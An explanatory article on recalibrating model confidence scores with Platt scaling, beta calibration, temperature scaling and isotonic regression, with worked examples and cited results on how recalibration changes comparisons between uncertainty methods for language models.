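# Recalibrating model confidences with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, and what it does to comparisons between uncertainty methods

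## Calibration, discrimination and the purpose of recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence scores after training. Someone collects a set of the model's answers, marks each one right or wrong, and fits a function from score to probability to them. The function's output then replaces the raw score, while the model does not change. The corrected scores usually match observed accuracy much better than the raw ones, and they rank the answers in nearly the same order. Together, these two effects complicate comparisons between methods of producing confidence scores.

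Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, ran five open language models on three sets of mathematics questions, which are convenient because a program can check the final number. They gave every answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Any procedure for producing such a score is an uncertainty method. One can average the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, show the model its own answer and read off the probability it gives to "True", or ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer comes back. Ma and colleagues separate constructing a score from later adjusting it to fit the observed accuracy. These two steps are easy to conflate, which causes much of the confusion in published comparisons.

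### Calibration

Scores are calibrated when stated probability agrees with observed frequency, so that answers given 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a condition on groups of answers. A single wrong answer with a score of 0.8 is not evidence against the score, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Weather forecasters checked their probabilities this way long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% group, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low.

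A reliability diagram plots the same table. It groups the answers into bins by confidence and shows one point per bin, with the bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical. Calibrated scores give points near the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The horizontal position should not be the bin's midpoint, because Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can put even perfectly calibrated scores off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width. The points don't show how many answers each bin holds, so many authors print a histogram alongside.

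Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Guo and colleagues credit it to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, from 2015. With n answers in all and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

Here is an invented case with 100 answers and three bins.

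| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.155. Taking the absolute gap in each bin matters because gaps in opposite directions would otherwise partly cancel. Overall mean confidence (0.665) exceeds overall accuracy (0.53) by only 0.135, because confidence is too low in the lowest bin and too high in the other two. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, and with few answers it tends to be too high for well-calibrated scores.

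### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the scale of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with a tie counting as one half.

Suppose three correct answers have scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers have scores 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer scores higher in four, ties in one (0.7 and 0.7) and scores lower in one (0.6 and 0.7). Counting the tie as half gives 4.5 out of 6, so AUROC is 0.75. This result depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five, or applying any other strictly increasing function, would leave it unchanged.

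An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, random confidence scores would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied oracles, which are language models trained to describe in words what is going on inside another model. The oracles had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. When the researchers asked an oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B to write down its confidence from 0 to 100, the AUROC was 0.404.

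The oracle built on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" as its confidence almost every time but was right 21.7% of the time, so its ECE was 0.783 and its AUROC was 0.500. If it had written "22" every time, its ECE would have been close to zero, but its AUROC would still have been 0.500.

Perfect calibration does not guarantee any discrimination, which is one half of the argument that the two properties are independent. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beyond sigmoids* that a constant forecast equal to the base rate, the overall share of correct answers, is perfectly calibrated. Such a forecast cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Torrielli and colleagues report ECE and AUROC together for this reason.

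Calibration can get worse while discrimination stays perfect. Suppose a method scores ten answers, giving 1 to each of the six correct ones and 0 to each of the four incorrect ones. If every score is halved, the correct answers have 0.5 and the incorrect ones 0. The correct answer still scores higher in all 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so AUROC stays at 1. But answers given 0.5 are now correct every time, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

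Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on the use. Someone who has time to check only a few answers by hand needs confidences that rank the answers well, even if they are badly scaled, but someone who acts automatically on every answer above a fixed threshold needs the values themselves to be accurate. If acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as discarding a right one, the best threshold according to decision theory is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, provided that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

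### The Brier score and log loss

Two other common measures respond to both properties at once. For an answer with confidence p,

- the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and p² if it is incorrect;
- log loss is −ln p if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − p) if it is incorrect.

Log loss and the Brier score are both averages over the answers, and lower is better. A confidence of 0.5 gives a log loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whether the answer is right or wrong. A confidence of 1 gives a log loss of zero if the answer is right and infinity if it is wrong, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. In the Brier score, each answer adds at most 1 to the sum that is averaged. Brier's original 1950 definition, which Silva Filho and colleagues still use, adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so gives twice this score. Brier scores from different papers are therefore directly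 comparable only if they use the same version.

Both measures are proper scoring rules: on average, the lowest loss goes to whoever reports the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose that answers of some kind are correct with probability q and that a method gives all of them p. The average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. Plenty of reasonable-looking losses fail this test. With q = 0.7, the plain absolute error averages 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and 0.30 for a claim of certainty, so it rewards exaggeration.

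The same line splits the Brier score into two parts. Averaged over all the answers, the first term is the calibration loss, the penalty for stating p when the frequency is q. The second is the refinement loss, which remains after perfect recalibration. In the three-bin example, if every answer has its bin's mean confidence, the calibration loss is 0.027 and the refinement loss is 0.219, for a Brier score of 0.246. A constant forecast of 0.53 would score 0.249. Taken at face value, the raw scores are therefore hardly better than a constant forecast, although they do order the answers to some extent (their AUROC is 0.68). Perfect recalibration would remove the calibration loss of 0.027 without changing that order.

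The ten-answer example shows how the four measures can disagree.

| Scores given to ten answers, six of them correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same scores, halved | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Of the last two rows, the halved scores have much worse calibration but a better Brier score and log loss. *Probability calibration*, from the user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a model with worse calibration can still have a lower Brier score if its discrimination is much better.

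### Recalibration and the three sets of data

Recalibration replaces each confidence score s with f(s), where the calibration map f depends only on the score. Two answers with the same score therefore receive the same probability, however different the questions. Recalibration does not change the answers, so accuracy stays the same. In the three-bin example, a good map would send 0.25 to about 0.30, 0.55 to about 0.40 and 0.90 to about 0.70.

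Recalibration can reduce ECE substantially with little labelled data. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents an uncertainty method for language models whose internals the user cannot inspect, reports an ECE of 0.271 for its raw scores and 0.050 after recalibration on about 100 labelled answers.

Looking up how often answers with a given score were correct cannot replace fitting f, as Kull and colleagues explain. If every score in the data occurs only once, each observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so the resulting map reproduces the labels perfectly but is useless on new answers. Practical methods therefore restrict the shape of f. They differ mainly in how tightly they restrict it, and looser restrictions require more labels.

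The data for all this come in three parts. The training set is whatever shaped the model or the uncertainty method. The calibration set consists of other labelled answers, on which one fits the map. The test set consists of labelled answers that played no part in either step, and it alone supplies the results one reports. (Many papers call the calibration set the validation set.)

Fitting the map on the model's training data tends to make scores overconfident, because a model usually does better on questions it trained on than on new ones. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 95% of the time on the training questions and 70% of the time elsewhere. A map fitted on the training questions would turn a calibrated 0.7 into an overconfident 0.95. It would also push low scores too close to 0. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*,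 describe the extreme case for boosted decision trees, which combine many decision trees into one classifier. When the trees are full-sized, the combination is often complex enough to separate the two classes in its training data completely. Isotonic regression, one of the standard ways to fit a map, would then return only 0s and 1s.

Testing a recalibration map on the calibration set used to fit it overstates how well it works. Isotonic regression has zero calibration error on that set by construction, regardless of its error on new answers.

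Recalibration can also look more effective than it is when the fitting and test sets share the same items, even if they share no samples. Torrielli and colleagues had 20 secret words and 300 samples for each. On the oracle built on Qwen3-8B, a map fitted on a random half of the samples reduced the ECE of the written confidence numbers from 0.579 to 0.009 on the other half. When they fitted the map on ten of the words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was 0.219, probably because some words were far easier than others. With answers chosen by majority among twenty samples, this oracle's accuracy ranged from 12% on "rock" to 83% on "moon", so the two sets of words could have quite different base rates. The random split hid this problem by putting every word in both halves. Its ECE of 0.009 is therefore a fair estimate for new samples about the same words but a poor one for new words.

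### Three maps and a practical question

Three methods of fitting f are standard. Platt (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve to the outputs of support vector machines, classifiers whose outputs are not probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) introduced isotonic regression for this purpose, which allows f to be any function that never decreases. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) introduced beta calibration, a three-parameter curve that can take shapes Platt's cannot. All three are still in use. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies them to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, along with temperature scaling, a one-parameter version of Platt's method.

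Recalibration takes little effort, so someone who has labels will recalibrate whichever method they choose. They need to know whether a method that beats another before recalibration still beats it afterwards, and they may not be able to tell from a comparison of raw scores.

Recalibration often changes which method looks best. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning methods on eight problems. Before recalibration, random forests, neural networks and bagged trees gave the best probabilities, and boosted trees did poorly. Afterwards, boosted trees had the lowest squared error of all ten. Torrielli and colleagues' results for the Qwen3-8B oracle include a similar case. Agreement between twenty sampled answers had an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.258 for the probability of a single answer. After Platt scaling on a random half of the data, the figures were 0.024 and 0.018, so agreement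 no longer had the lower ECE, although it needs twenty times as many generations. The two methods' AUROCs, 0.829 and 0.840, were already close before recalibration.

A low ECE after recalibration is also weak evidence that a method is good. The written numbers that reached an ECE of 0.009 on the same oracle had an AUROC of 0.516.

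## Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling and beta calibration both choose the calibration map from a fixed family of curves. A Platt curve has two parameters and a beta curve has three, so neither method needs many labels. But extra labels do not help if no curve in the family has the right shape. A restricted form of beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)). Many papers call that version "Platt scaling", although it behaves quite differently from Platt scaling on the raw score.

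### Platt's curve

For an answer with score s, Platt scaling gives the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γs + δ))).

When γ is above zero, the curve is S-shaped and passes through 0.5 at s = −δ/γ, where its slope is γ/4. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = γs + δ, so the method is logistic regression with the score as its only input, and it assumes that the log-odds of being correct rise linearly with the score. Software often keeps Platt's notation, 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), in which A is negative when higher scores are better.

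The curve is exactly right if the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with different means, μ₁ and μ₀, and the same variance v. Each density is then a constant times exp(−(s − mean)²/(2v)). Dividing one by the other cancels the constant and the s² terms:

density among correct answers / density among incorrect answers = exp(γ(s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)), with γ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/v.

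By Bayes' rule, this ratio times the ratio of correct to incorrect answers gives the odds that an answer with score s is correct. If a share π of all answers is correct, the log-odds are γs + δ, with

δ = ln(π/(1 − π)) − γ(μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. Then γ = 0.2/0.04 = 5. If half of the answers are correct, δ is −3 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.73. If 80% are correct, δ is −1.61 and the same score becomes 0.92. If the variances differed, the log-odds would contain an s² term and no Platt scaling curve would be exactly right.

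Normal distributions are sufficient but not necessary, because, as Kull and colleagues point out, only the ratio of the two densities has to behave like a ratio of equal-variance normals. Platt justified the curve differently. According to the blog post *svm probabilities* (2013), he observed that the scores of each class seemed to follow exponential curves between the margins of a support vector machine, where its classifications are least certain. A ratio of two exponentials is also an exponential, so Bayes' rule leads to the same formula.

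### Fitting the curve

The usual way to fit γ and δ is to minimise log loss on the calibration set, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels. Write yᵢ for the label of answer i (1 if correct, 0 if not) and pᵢ for its fitted probability. At the minimum, two equations hold:

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σ sᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The first makes the average fitted probability equal the share of correct answers in the calibration set, even if the curve has the wrong shape, so this equality is not evidence of a good fit.

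Small calibration sets can cause a different problem. If every correct answer happens to score above every incorrect one, log loss keeps falling as γ grows, and the curve turns into a jump from 0 to 1. Platt's remedy was to soften the labels. With N₊ correct and N₋ incorrect answers, the fit uses these targets in place of 1 and 0:

- (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a correct answer;
- 1/(N₋ + 2) for an incorrect answer.

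With 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers, the targets are 91/92 = 0.989 and 1/12 = 0.083. The first formula is the Bayesian estimate of a probability after N₊ successes in N₊ trials, if every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The second is the same estimate for the incorrect answers, which count as trials with no successes.

Softening matters most when there are few labels. With nine correct answers and one incorrect one, the targets are 0.909 and 0.333, and the fitted probabilities average 0.85 rather than 0.90. With 90 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, they average 0.899. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that many implementations leave the softening out. Some authors use the name "logistic calibration" only for the version with plain 0/1 labels.

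In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng proved that the loss with softened targets is convex, with a single minimum unless all scores are equal. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which uses one answer's target for every answer in part of the loss. Even with the bug fixed, Platt's algorithm averaged 589 overflow errors per problem on 110 fitting problems built from one dataset, while their replacement algorithm had none. The replacement has been part of LIBSVM, a library for support vector machines, since version 2.6. A standard logistic regression routine is now a better choice for fitting the curve than the 1999 pseudocode.

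### What goes wrong on raw probabilities

A support vector machine can output any real number, but many confidence scores are already probabilities between 0 and 1. Platt's curve has two weaknesses on such scores.

Platt scaling can miscalibrate scores that were already calibrated, because its family of curves does not include the identity map, p = s. Suppose calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labels are unlimited. The Platt curve with the lowest log loss then has a γ of about 5.2 and its midpoint at 0.5.

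| Calibrated score | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Platt scaling | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

ECE rises from 0 to about 0.027. This is small compared with the errors of a badly calibrated method, but the error is largest at the ends of the confidence scale, where answers that are wrong 1% of the time are now given a 7% chance of being wrong.

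The second weakness concerns overconfident methods, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. Platt scaling can't make these scores less extreme while keeping the differences between them, because it models the log-odds of being correct as a straight line in the raw score. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.5 are right half the time, those with 0.95 are right 81% of the time and those with 0.999 are right 97% of the time. The log-odds are then 0, 1.47 and 3.45. Between 0.95 and 0.999, the log-odds rise by 1.98 while the score rises by only 0.049, so the line would need a slope of about 40. With that slope, it would rise by 18 between 0.5 and 0.95 instead of 1.47, and no other single slope fits both intervals well.

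Kull and colleagues found this in real data when they recalibrated a version of the boosting method AdaBoost that tends to give extreme scores, using a dataset of satellite images. Platt scaling raised its log loss from 0.041 to 0.053. The scikit-learn guide describes Platt scaling as most effective when the calibration set is small, or when the model is underconfident and its errors are similar at both ends of the scale.

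### Beta calibration

Normal distributions are an odd assumption for scores between 0 and 1, since they extend to infinity in both directions. Kull and colleagues replaced them with beta distributions, which live on that interval. A beta distribution with shape parameters α and β has density

s^(α−1) (1 − s)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Give correct answers the parameters α₁ and β₁ and incorrect ones α₀ and β₀. Dividing the two densities leaves a constant times sᵃ/(1 − s)ᵇ, with a = α₁ − α₀ and b = β₀ − β₁. If eᶜ stands for that constant times the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, the odds of being correct are eᶜ sᵃ/(1 − s)ᵇ, and therefore

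p = 1 / (1 + 1/(eᶜ sᵃ/(1 − s)ᵇ)).

For example, let the scores of correct answers have density 4s³ (α₁ = 4, β₁ = 1) and those of incorrect answers 6s(1 − s) (α₀ = β₀ = 2). The ratio of the first density to the second is (2/3)s²/(1 − s). If 60% of answers are correct, multiplying this ratio by the base odds of 1.5 gives odds of s²/(1 − s), so a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. Calibration then maps a score of 0.8 to 0.76 (odds of 3.2) and a score of 0.5 to 0.33 (odds of 0.5).

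Like Platt scaling, beta calibration only requires the ratio of the two classes' score densities to fit. Kull and colleagues show two datasets on which beta distributions match a random forest's scores for one class rather poorly, yet beta calibration gives nearly the same probabilities as the separately fitted distributions.

On the log-odds scale the map is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c.

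The parameter a controls the correction of low scores because the second term almost vanishes near s = 0, and b controls the correction of high scores because the first term almost vanishes near s = 1. The parameter c raises or lowers all the calibrated scores. The map is the identity when a = b = 1 and c = 0, whereas Platt's family doesn't include the identity. The three other maps below all have c = 0.

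| Raw score | a = b = 0.5 | a = b = 2 | a = 1, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The map with a = b = 0.5 pulls extreme scores toward 0.5. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, and the map takes their square root, 4.36, which gives a probability of 4.36/5.36 = 0.81. For a score of 0.99, the odds fall from 99 to 9.95, which gives 0.91. With a = b = 2, the map pushes scores away from 0.5, which corrects underconfidence. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it corrects overconfidence in high scores and barely changes the lowest ones.

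A method that counts the same evidence twice becomes overconfident in exactly the way that a = b = 0.5 corrects. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every input as independent evidence, does this when one input is a copy of another. If the evidence supports a probability of about 0.81, the odds are 4.36. Counting it twice squares the odds to 19, so the classifier reports 0.95. If it counts the evidence k times, setting a = b = 1/k and c = 0 corrects the error exactly.

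Because the beta family includes the identity map, a fitted beta curve can also indicate whether scores need recalibrating. Kull and colleagues used this to build a statistical test that compares the area between the fitted curve and the diagonal with the areas that calibrated scores would produce by chance. A large area is good evidence of miscalibration, but a small area is weaker evidence of calibration, since the true map may be far from the diagonal even when the closest beta curve is near it.

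### A fitting recipe

In the log-odds formula, a, b and c appear as the coefficients of a logistic regression with two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s). Any standard package can therefore fit the curve:

1. Move scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward, because their logarithms are infinite.
2. For each answer in the calibration set, compute ln s and −ln(1 − s).
3. Run a logistic regression of the labels on these two inputs. The coefficients are a and b, and the intercept is c.
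4. If a or b is negative, set it to zero, drop that input and fit again.
5. Apply the formula to new scores, treating 0s and 1s as in step 1.

Many packages penalise large coefficients by default. This pulls a and b towards 0, whereas the identity map has a = b = 1, so the penalty should be switched off or made negligible.

Step 4 keeps the map from decreasing. With a negative a, for instance, probabilities would fall as scores rose from 0. This never happened in Kull and colleagues' experiments, but noisy scores and small calibration sets make it more likely. Setting a coefficient to zero also limits the map's range. With b = 0, for example, the probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + exp(−c)). Platt's γ can also come out negative, which would reverse the order of the answers.

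The limit chosen in step 1 deserves more thought than it usually gets. Language models often write "100" as their confidence, and twenty sampled answers often all agree, so a large share of the scores can be exactly 1. The limit determines where these scores fall on the log-odds scale, and it is arbitrary. A limit of 0.999 puts them at 6.9, while a limit of 0.999999 puts them at 13.8, twice as far from zero. This changes the fitted slope, which changes the probabilities of all the other answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of 0.001 and 0.999 when converting stated probabilities to log-odds to measure how far evidence moves a model. Researchers should fix the limit before looking at the test results, and report it in their papers. Platt scaling on raw scores avoids the problem because it doesn't take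 the logarithm of the score.

Beta calibration also needs scores between 0 and 1. When an output f can be any real number, Kull and colleagues first convert it to a score s with the fixed curve s = 1/(1 + exp(−f)).

### Two versions of Platt scaling

If a = b, the beta map reduces to a single logarithm:

a ln s − a ln(1 − s) + c = a ln(s/(1 − s)) + c.

The right-hand side is Platt's straight line, with γ = a and δ = c, applied to the log-odds of the score instead of the score. Beta calibration with a = b is therefore logistic regression on the log-odds. Kull and colleagues trace this two-parameter map to work by Lichtenstein and others in 1977, under the name "linear in log odds".

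This version is arguably closer to what Platt did than applying the original formula to probabilities, because log-odds, like Platt's inputs, can be any real number. For a support vector machine, it is identical to Platt's original method, since turning the output f into a probability with the fixed curve above and then taking log-odds gives back f.

Papers call both versions "Platt scaling". Igoe and colleagues use the name for the log-odds version. They asked language models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given the results of related experiments, and fitted the map on each half of the cases to correct the other. This reduced the calibration error, computed by smoothing instead of binning, from 0.239 to 0.031 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.260 to 0.024 for GPT-5.6-sol. Phelps and colleagues use "traditional Platt's scaling" for the version on raw probabilities.

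The surest way to tell which version a paper used is to look at what went into the logistic regression. If the paper gives only a formula, a logit or ln(p/(1 − p)) on the input side means the log-odds version. Several other clues help when the method section is vague:

- The raw version sends scores of 0 and 1 to values strictly between 0 and 1, so recalibrated scores often stop well short of both ends. The log-odds version leaves 0 and 1 where they are, apart from any limit on extreme scores.
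- A slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 mean "almost no correction" in the log-odds version. In the raw version, the calibrated scores in the earlier example needed a slope of 5.2.
- In the R package for beta calibration by Kull and colleagues, the option "am" fits the log-odds version and "abm" fits all three parameters.

The "sigmoid" option in scikit-learn can fit either the log-odds or the raw version of Platt scaling, because it works on the classifier's own output, which may be a decision value or a probability. It fits the log-odds version for logistic regression, whose decision value is already the log-odds, and the raw version for a random forest, which outputs only probabilities.

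A common confidence score for language models is ℓ, the average log-probability of the words in an answer. Applying Platt scaling to ℓ gives a third version of the method. If ℓ = ln s, then γℓ + δ = γ ln s + δ, which is beta calibration with b = 0 and has the ceiling of 1/(1 + exp(−δ)) described above.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, divides the network's logits (its raw outputs, one per possible answer) by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. T is fitted on held-out data, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two possible outcomes, dividing the logits by T also divides the log-odds by T, so temperature scaling is the log-odds version of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and no intercept. The map with a = b = 0.5 has a temperature of 2.

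Without an intercept, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and no other score can cross it. Temperature scaling could therefore lower the Gemma-2-9B oracle's near-constant "100" towards 0.5 but never to the oracle's actual accuracy of 0.22, whereas an intercept makes the correction easy. In Igoe and colleagues' study, half of the hypotheses were true but the models' stated probabilities were too low overall, and changing the slope alone could not have raised them all.

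With more than two possible answers, the top probability after temperature scaling depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. For example, a model might give the options probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on one question and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on another. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The top probability becomes 0.55 on the first question and 0.46 on the second. Results for temperature scaling on full sets of options therefore do not automatically apply when only one confidence score per answer is available.

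### The 2017 experiments

Kull and colleagues tested the maps on 41 public datasets of 96 to 101,500 examples each. They turned every task into a yes/no question by setting the largest class against the rest. The classifiers were Naive Bayes and two implementations of AdaBoost, one of which pushes its scores to the extremes while the other pulls them towards 0.5. Each result is an average over ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation. Within each training portion, they trained the classifier on two thirds of the data and fitted the map on the remaining third. They repeated this until each third had been used to fit a map, then averaged the three recalibrated classifiers.

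For the AdaBoost version with extreme scores, they ranked the four options by log loss on every dataset, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks and four of the individual results.

| | Uncalibrated | Platt (raw scores) | Isotonic | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, 41 datasets | 3.20 | 2.41 | 3.12 | 1.27 |
| Log loss, sonar | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.486 | 0.404 |
| Log loss, glass | 0.696 | 0.485 | 0.560 | 0.489 |
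| Log loss, landsat-satellite | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Log loss, waveform-5000 | 0.253 | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.252 |

Beta calibration had a lower log loss than Platt scaling on 36 of the 41 datasets. Compared with no recalibration, Platt scaling increased log loss on 14 datasets and beta calibration on only one. These counts don't show how large the differences were. On sonar, where the raw scores were very poor, each method cut log loss by more than half, and the choice between them mattered much less than recalibrating at all.

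The results for the other classifiers fit the theory. With Naive Bayes, which also gives extreme scores, beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling on both log loss and the Brier score. With the AdaBoost version that pulls scores towards 0.5, the difference was not significant. In a longer version of the study, Kull and colleagues added four more classifiers and again found no case where another method was significantly better than beta calibration.

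These experiments, often given as a reason to prefer beta calibration to Platt scaling, use the raw-score version of Platt scaling. Part of beta calibration's advantage comes from using logarithms of the score. When Kull and colleagues included the log-odds version in the comparison, it ranked second to full beta calibration on log loss for both classifiers with extreme scores, ahead of raw-score Platt scaling. It ranked behind raw-score Platt scaling for the AdaBoost version that pulls scores towards 0.5, so their closing remark that all versions of beta calibration outperform Platt's method is too strong. The experiments support the third parameter less strongly than they support using log-odds on overconfident scores. The classifiers also predate language models, whose written confidences often take only a few distinct values.

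### After undersampling

The choice between raw scores and log-odds matters a lot when the base rate in the training data differs from the base rate in use. In fraud detection, for example, positive cases are rare, so people often keep all of them and train on a random fraction r of the negatives. This undersampling makes the model overestimate the probability of fraud. Similarly, a model trained to predict whether answers are correct will underestimate that probability if someone discards most of the correct answers to balance the classes.

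If the model is perfect on the undersampled data, its odds are too high by a factor of 1/r. The correction is therefore a constant shift on the log-odds scale:

true log-odds = ln r + model's log-odds.

Phelps and colleagues prove that the raw version of Platt scaling does not contain this map, although the log-odds version does, with a = 1 and c = ln r. With r = 0.1, a score of 0.5 should become 0.09, 0.9 should become 0.47 and 0.99 should become 0.91. The correct curve is steepest at the top, where the raw version's S-shaped curve may already be flattening. In one of their simulations, where about 0.2% of cases were positive, the raw version severely underestimated the probabilities of the cases most likely to be positive, which are usually the ones that matter most.

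The failure is easy to overlook because Platt scaling on raw scores still improves calibration a lot by removing most of the overestimate. Phelps and colleagues could measure the remaining error because they had simulated the data and knew the true probabilities. The table gives the root mean squared error of the recalibrated probabilities when 11% of cases were positive and the calibration set held a million cases. The last column replaces the straight line in log-odds with a generalized additive model, which fits a flexible smooth curve.

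| Model before recalibration | Platt, raw scores | Platt, log-odds | Log-odds with smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the undersampled data | 0.0087 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Pushes scores towards 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 |
| Pushes scores towards 0 and 1 | 0.0248 | 0.0087 | 0.0017 |

Raw-score Platt scaling does best in the second row because that model's scores are a linear function of the correct log-odds, except where they are cut off at 0 and 1. In the third row, even the log-odds version has the wrong shape, because multiplying the log-odds by a constant does not correct every kind of overconfidence. The Brier score barely changes with these differences in fit. For the perfect model, it was 0.0928 with raw scores and 0.0927 with log-odds, although the error in the probabilities differed by a factor of twenty.

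The pattern also appeared in real data on forest cover, where 7% of cases were positive. Phelps and colleagues kept a tenth of the negatives to train a small neural network, then recalibrated it on data with the original base rate. Total log loss on the test set was 523 with raw-score Platt scaling and 493 with the log-odds version. Applying the shift of ln r directly, without fitting anything, gave 500. They recommend the log-odds version with a smooth curve unless there is reason to think raw-score Platt scaling would have suited the model even without undersampling. But the smallest calibration set in their simulations had 100,000 cases, and when positives were rare, even that was sometimes too few for the smooth curve to outperform a straight line.

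An unsuitable map can also change which model has the lowest log loss. In the simulation, the perfect model had a slightly higher log loss than the model that pushed its scores towards 0.5 when Platt scaling was applied to the raw scores, but a lower one when it was applied to the log-odds.

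## Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises. Of all the functions with that property, it chooses the one closest to the labels. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, describes it as probably the most widely adopted method that assumes no particular curve. It can correct distortions that Platt scaling and beta calibration cannot, but it needs more labels and often outputs probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

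### The fitting problem

Sort the n answers in the calibration set by score, from lowest to highest, and let yᵢ again be the label of answer i. Isotonic regression finds the values r₁ to rₙ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ.

The sum is n times the Brier score on the calibration set. The fit depends only on the order of the scores, so raw probabilities, log-odds and any other increasing function of the score give the same fitted values. The choice between raw probabilities and log-odds matters a lot for Platt scaling, but isotonic regression can use the raw probabilities and avoid the arbitrary limit that log-odds need for scores of exactly 1.

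In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) justify the non-decreasing constraint on the grounds that people use scores in thresholds and top-k lists, which depend on the ranking. A non-decreasing map may tie two answers but never reverses their order.

Isotonic regression must assign equal values to answers with equal scores. This matters for methods with few distinct scores, such as agreement between twenty samples. If observed accuracy already rises from each distinct score to the next, isotonic regression returns those accuracies. It changes them only where a higher score has a lower accuracy.

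### Pool adjacent violators

The standard algorithm for this problem, pool adjacent violators (PAV), dates from 1955:

1. Put each answer in a block of its own, with its label as the block's value.
2. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two. The new value is the share of correct answers in the merged block.
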